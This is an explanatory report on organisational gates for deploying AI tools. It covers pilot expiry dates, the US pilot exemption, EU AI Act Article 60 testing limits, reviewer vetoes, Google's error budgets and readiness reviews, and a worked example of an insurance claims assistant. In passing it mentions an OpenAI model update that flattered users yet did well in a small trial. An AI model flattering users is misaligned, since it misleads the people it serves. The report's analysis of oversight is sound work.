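### Pilots that end and limits on growth

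An expiry date ends a pilot's permission unless someone renews it. It works best when it is built into the access system, so that accounts expire on that date and users have to ask for more time. If the date appears only in a project plan, somebody has to remember it and then take the tool away from colleagues.

Pressure usually comes at renewal, because by then people may depend on the tool. Suppose managers renew 80% of three-month pilots at each renewal date. After a year 41% would still be running, and after two years 17%. Under a rule that allowed only one renewal, no pilot could run past six months without passing a full review.

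The American government exempts pilots of "limited scale and duration" from its minimum practices for high-impact AI but sets no maximum for either. The exemption is in an OMB memo that PolicyRisk listed as still in force in May 2026. An agency must keep a central record of the certificates that let pilots go ahead, but a certificate has no automatic end date.

An agency that grants a waiver has to renew it every year, report it to OMB and publish a summary of the reasons. The memo requires none of this for a pilot, so an official in a hurry has a reason to call a project a pilot. That reason became stronger in April 2026, when agencies reached the deadline for documenting the minimum practices. The officer who certifies pilots also has a duty to promote AI in the agency, which may make it harder to refuse. An agency could fix much of this itself by writing a maximum number of users and an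 end date into every certificate.

Article 60 of the EU AI Act limits how long companies can test certain high-risk AI systems in real conditions before selling them or putting them into service. The company sends a test plan to the national authority and registers the test. It may then test for as long as it needs to, up to six months, and can extend the test by up to six more if it notifies the authority first.

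If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the test counts as approved, except in countries whose law does not recognise approval by silence. An overworked authority could therefore let a risky test begin without reading the plan. When the permitted time runs out, the default is to stop. Under the Act, a test is exempt from counting as putting a system into service only while the company meets all the conditions, so a company that overran would lose that exemption. But the software would not stop by itself, so the authority would have to notice the overrun.

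An amendment published on EUR-Lex in 2026 extended Article 60 to AI in more kinds of product, including medical devices, but did not change the time limit. The new rules have applied since 2 August, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*. The amendment also lets countries allow tests of AI in products such as cars and aircraft. These tests have the same time limit, but the company and the authority must first agree on a plan, so a company can't start a test just because the authority hasn't replied.

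A time limit on pilots applies only to projects that somebody has declared as pilots. A usage threshold can cover the others. Software counts the people who use a tool, or the decisions it affects, and opens a review when the total reaches a set number. The search software that Bandara and colleagues propose could supply part of this count without collecting prompts.

The company also has to choose what happens when a tool reaches the user threshold. A busy manager can ignore an email alert. If the software stops adding users, people who already have the tool can keep working, but anyone who wants it to spread has to arrange a review. A team could still avoid the limit by sharing one account or saving a second copy of the tool under another name, and managers could raise the limit whenever a popular tool reached it. It makes sense to count decisions as well as people, because one analyst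 who uses AI to sort 5,000 claims a month affects more customers than twenty colleagues who use it to polish their emails.

### The power to refuse

The team that wants to launch gives its test results to an independent reviewer outside the team, and cannot launch without the reviewer's written agreement. Only one named person can overrule a refusal, and that person has to give reasons.

A launch team can weaken the reviewers' veto without openly challenging it. It can leave out awkward results, hand them over the night before the launch, or call the launch a trial that needs no approval. If the launching company employs the reviewers, as Boeing did, its executives can also influence the reviewers' pay and promotion. So besides the right to refuse, a reviewer needs direct access to the tests and a manager who gains nothing from an early launch.

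Some companies deliberately give reviewers no veto. *Production Readiness Reviews* (Alves, 2025) describes an advisory review based on experience at several companies. Developers fill in a questionnaire on topics such as alarms, backups and ways the system could fail. Two engineers from outside the team then meet the developers two to four times and list the risks, and the developers generally decide which to fix. Alves tells teams at the start that the reviewers are not gatekeepers.

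Developers may be more open about weaknesses when nobody can stop their launch. Teams often admitted, for example, that they had kept a software library's default settings. But a team with a deadline can read the list of weaknesses and launch anyway. The results also go by email to the team's managers, who can't later say nobody told them. Alves warns that even these reviewers can become a bottleneck when several teams need them before the same event, and recommends recruiting senior engineers from other departments.

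Any reviewer will find it easier to refuse approval if the company has something else to launch, as OpenAI said it had with GPT-4o. For an internal tool, the fallback may be the old program or the people who used to do the work. Staff need to practice the fallback regularly, because they forget the old method and managers are tempted to drop it to save money.

Google forces such practice with Chubby, an internal service that helps programs on different computers coordinate. Chubby failed so rarely that other teams built products that could not work without it. If it has too few real failures in a quarter, Google deliberately switches it off for a short time. An insurance company could switch off an experimental tool for one morning a month. If work stopped, managers would learn that the tool had become a production system in practice, while they could still switch it back on.

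### Google's readiness reviews and error budgets

Google's *The Evolving SRE Engagement Model* describes a production readiness review that a service must pass before site reliability engineers (SREs) take it over, but not before it launches. SREs keep important services running and respond to failures. In the review, one to three SREs agree on goals with the service's developers and check the service against a list. They then fix weaknesses together, train the rest of the SRE team and gradually hand over responsibility.

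In the original form of this review, the service was usually public already. If nobody acted, the developers went on running it themselves. This protected the reviewers from launch pressure, because their refusal didn't delay a launch. But the review also did nothing to keep an untested service away from users.

Google's review was slow, typically taking two or three site reliability engineers (SREs) two or three quarters for each service. Google began involving SREs during design and built shared software that already met many of their standards. A company could similarly offer staff an AI workspace with built-in access limits, activity records and an off switch. Reviewers could then concentrate on what is new about each tool.

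After launch, Google uses a different control, the *error budget*, which is the amount of failure that a reliability target permits. With a target of 99.9% over 30 days, the budget is

30 days × 24 hours × 60 minutes × 0.001 = 43.2 minutes

Google's *Availability Table* gives the same figure. Google's *Embracing Risk* explains that the company usually counts failed requests instead of minutes, because some part of a worldwide service is nearly always working. A service that receives a million requests would have a budget of 1,000 failures.

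*Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) requires a team to stop all releases except security fixes and repairs for the most urgent faults if its service has exceeded its error budget over the previous four weeks. Releases resume once the service is back within its target. Any single incident that uses more than 20% of the budget, or 8.6 of the 43.2 minutes, requires a written investigation.

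Suppose a service is allowed 43.2 minutes of downtime in any 30-day period, and it has a 30-minute outage on day 1 and a 20-minute outage on day 11. The team has overspent by 6.8 minutes and must stop releasing. The first outage drops out of the 30-day window on day 31, so the freeze lasts 20 days. Hilton, Warner and Bramley (2018), in *Good housekeeping for error budgets*, prefer this rolling window to calendar months. With calendar months, a team that overspent on day 1 would wait until the next month, while one that overspent on day 28 might not have to delay anything.

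This design should resist a deadline better than a committee does, because managers agree to the rule before they know whose launch it will delay, and a measurement triggers it. They can still overrule it. Under Thurgood's policy, the chief technology officer settles disputes. Hilton and colleagues describe a "silver bullet", a strictly limited right for product managers to release one critical feature during a freeze. They recommend treating each use as a failure and investigating why it was needed. Managers may still launch to meet a deadline, but doing so leaves a record and less room for another exception.

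The rule also needs support from senior leaders. Google's *Implementing SLOs* warns about targets "without teeth", which nobody uses to make decisions. In Google's survey of 572 software professionals, 46% said they used reliability targets, and about 90% of those who answered a question about missed targets reported taking some action. Most described an internal response, which could be anything from a meeting to a freeze, so the survey doesn't show how many companies would delay an important launch.

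Staged release helps a team stay within its budget. The team gives a new version to a small share of users, watches for faults, and either widens the release or restores the old version. A bad version that reaches everyone for an hour uses 60 minutes of budget, which is more than the month's allowance, while one that reaches 5% of users for the same hour uses the equivalent of only three minutes. Under a deadline, the team may shorten each stage until slow faults have no time to appear. Release software that enforces a minimum time at each stage would make that harder.

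Both methods detect only problems that the company measures. If an AI tool replies promptly to every request but a tenth of its answers are wrong, an error budget based on failed requests would show no problem. OpenAI's flattering update likewise did well in a trial with a small number of users. A company would have to count wrong answers too, usually by having people check a sample. An error budget also starts only when people begin using a service, so it can't replace a test before first use.

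### A score based on the weakest part

When a tool must be tested before use, a hurried team may do the easy checks and skip the rest. *The ML Test Score* (Breck, Cai and colleagues at Google, 2017) lists 28 tests and monitoring needs, drawn from experience with a wide range of machine-learning systems, with seven each for data, the model, infrastructure and monitoring. A test that runs automatically on a schedule earns twice as much credit as one that somebody runs by hand and documents.

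The final score is the lowest of the four section scores. Counting an automatic test as one point and a manual test as half, two teams might compare like this:

| Section | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 7 | 3 |
| Model | 7 | 3 |
| Infrastructure | 6 | 3 |
| Monitoring | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 20 | 12 |
| Final score | 0 | 3 |

Team A has done more work but would not notice if its system went wrong, and its score of zero classes it as a research project. It can raise the score only by starting to monitor, so teams are not tempted to make up for a missing check by doing more of the easy ones.

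The protection works only between sections. Team B could have earned its three points for data with the three easiest tests and skipped the one that mattered most. The score also becomes a gate only when a company decides what score a launch requires and who checks it. A team that scores its own work can rush a test, record the result and get the points. The list suits companies that train their own models better than those that rent a chatbot, because a customer can't inspect the supplier's training data.

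### The claims assistant under three designs

The insurance company's assistant went through none of these gates, although three of them could have stopped it at different moments.

| Design | When it would have stopped the assistant | What the company could still have done | How the assistant might have got through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default-deny: the chatbot accepts live claims only in workspaces set up for letters and summaries | Week 2, at the first live claim | Carried on testing with old claims | The makers ask for a "summary" that ends with the name of a queue |
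| A pilot for at most five users, with access ending after eight weeks | Week 6, when the makers share it with a team of twelve | Let the two makers continue while somebody measured its accuracy | The makers never register a pilot, or they email the instructions to colleagues |
| A threshold: no new users after the twentieth | Soon after the storm, when other teams join | Let the first team continue, with the two sorters still in their old jobs | Each team saves its own copy, and the software counts the copies separately |

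The earliest gate is the easiest to obey because nobody depends on the assistant in week 2, but it relies most on the makers describing their purpose honestly. The user threshold doesn't depend on their honesty, but by then a team of twelve has come to like the tool. A company could use both gates and check for near-identical copies when it counts users.

All three designs would lead to a review before the manager moved the two sorters in month six. That timing matters because the sorters are both the fallback and the best source of correct answers. Reviewers could give them and the assistant the same 500 claims and compare the results. If the assistant got 4% wrong, its true error rate would probably be between about 2.5% and 6%. The makers' original test on fifty old claims could not have been as informative, because even with a perfect score, the assistant's true error rate could have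 been nearly 6%.

### Learning from limited use or testing first

Some faults appear only in real work, such as the behaviour in Mythos Preview that Anthropic's 24-hour test missed. A gate that requires complete evidence before any use may therefore require evidence that can only come from real work.

The size of a trial strongly affects whether it reveals rare mistakes. Suppose the assistant makes a serious mistake in one claim out of every thousand. A test on 500 old claims would have a 61% chance of containing no such mistake. A pilot on 5,000 live claims would almost certainly contain one, but would harm about five customers on average. That harm may be acceptable if the company can correct a mistake within a day, but not if each mistake leaves somebody without urgent medical treatment.

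The case for learning from use also depends on someone checking the results. If no one does, the five customers suffer and the company learns nothing. People also come to depend on a tool while they learn about it, so a pilot can make the tool harder to refuse even as it provides reasons to refuse it.

A "dark launch" avoids part of the choice. Google sometimes sends a share of real requests to a new service as well as the old one, and discards the new service's replies. The insurance company could let the assistant sort every incoming claim for a month while only the human sorters' decisions counted. The company would find the one-in-a-thousand mistake without harming anybody. But it wouldn't learn how handlers behave once they trust the assistant, such as how soon they stop checking. It would need a pilot to learn that, preferably one in which reviewers keep checking a sample after the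 handlers stop.

Testing before use therefore makes most sense when a mistake would be serious, hard to notice or impossible to undo. Limited use is easier to defend when mistakes are simple to correct and the people affected have agreed to take part. Article 60 and the American pilot exemption both allow some learning from use, but only Article 60 limits how long learning can justify that use.

### What strict gates cost

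The most obvious drawback of a review is delay. The assistant saves a team of twelve about 60 hours a week, so they would lose roughly 1,560 hours during a six-month review. Whether the delay is a loss overall depends on the tool. If the assistant also wastes 100 hours of customers' time each week, the same delay saves customers 2,600 hours. Nobody knows which kind of tool they have until somebody tests it, which is a reason to run short tests first and reserve long ones for tools that pass.

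A freeze can also lead to failures after it ends. Hilton and colleagues report that when Google stops releases for an event such as Black Friday, the following week has unusually many failures because all the delayed changes reach users together. They suggest milder measures before a full freeze. For example, a team that normally spends 5% of its time on reliability might spend half its time on it until the service meets its target again.

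Strict gates may also lead people to hide their use of unapproved tools, so a fall in applications or recorded breaches does not prove that a gate works. An amnesty could encourage people to disclose some of these tools, if they can keep using low-risk ones during review.

Routine exceptions, such as NASA's repeated waivers for the shuttle's booster joint, are easier to detect if each one leaves a record. A quota, such as two exceptions per department each year, would force managers to choose which deadlines matter. But a real emergency might arrive after they have used both, and people would then relabel the work or ignore the rule.

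Alternatively, a company can keep allowing exceptions but make each one short, charge the later review to the department that requested the exception, and publish the number of exceptions every quarter. If 30 of 40 launches received an exception, either the gate is too strict for most of them or managers are too willing to overrule it. The company could find out which by giving some of those 30 tools the review they skipped.
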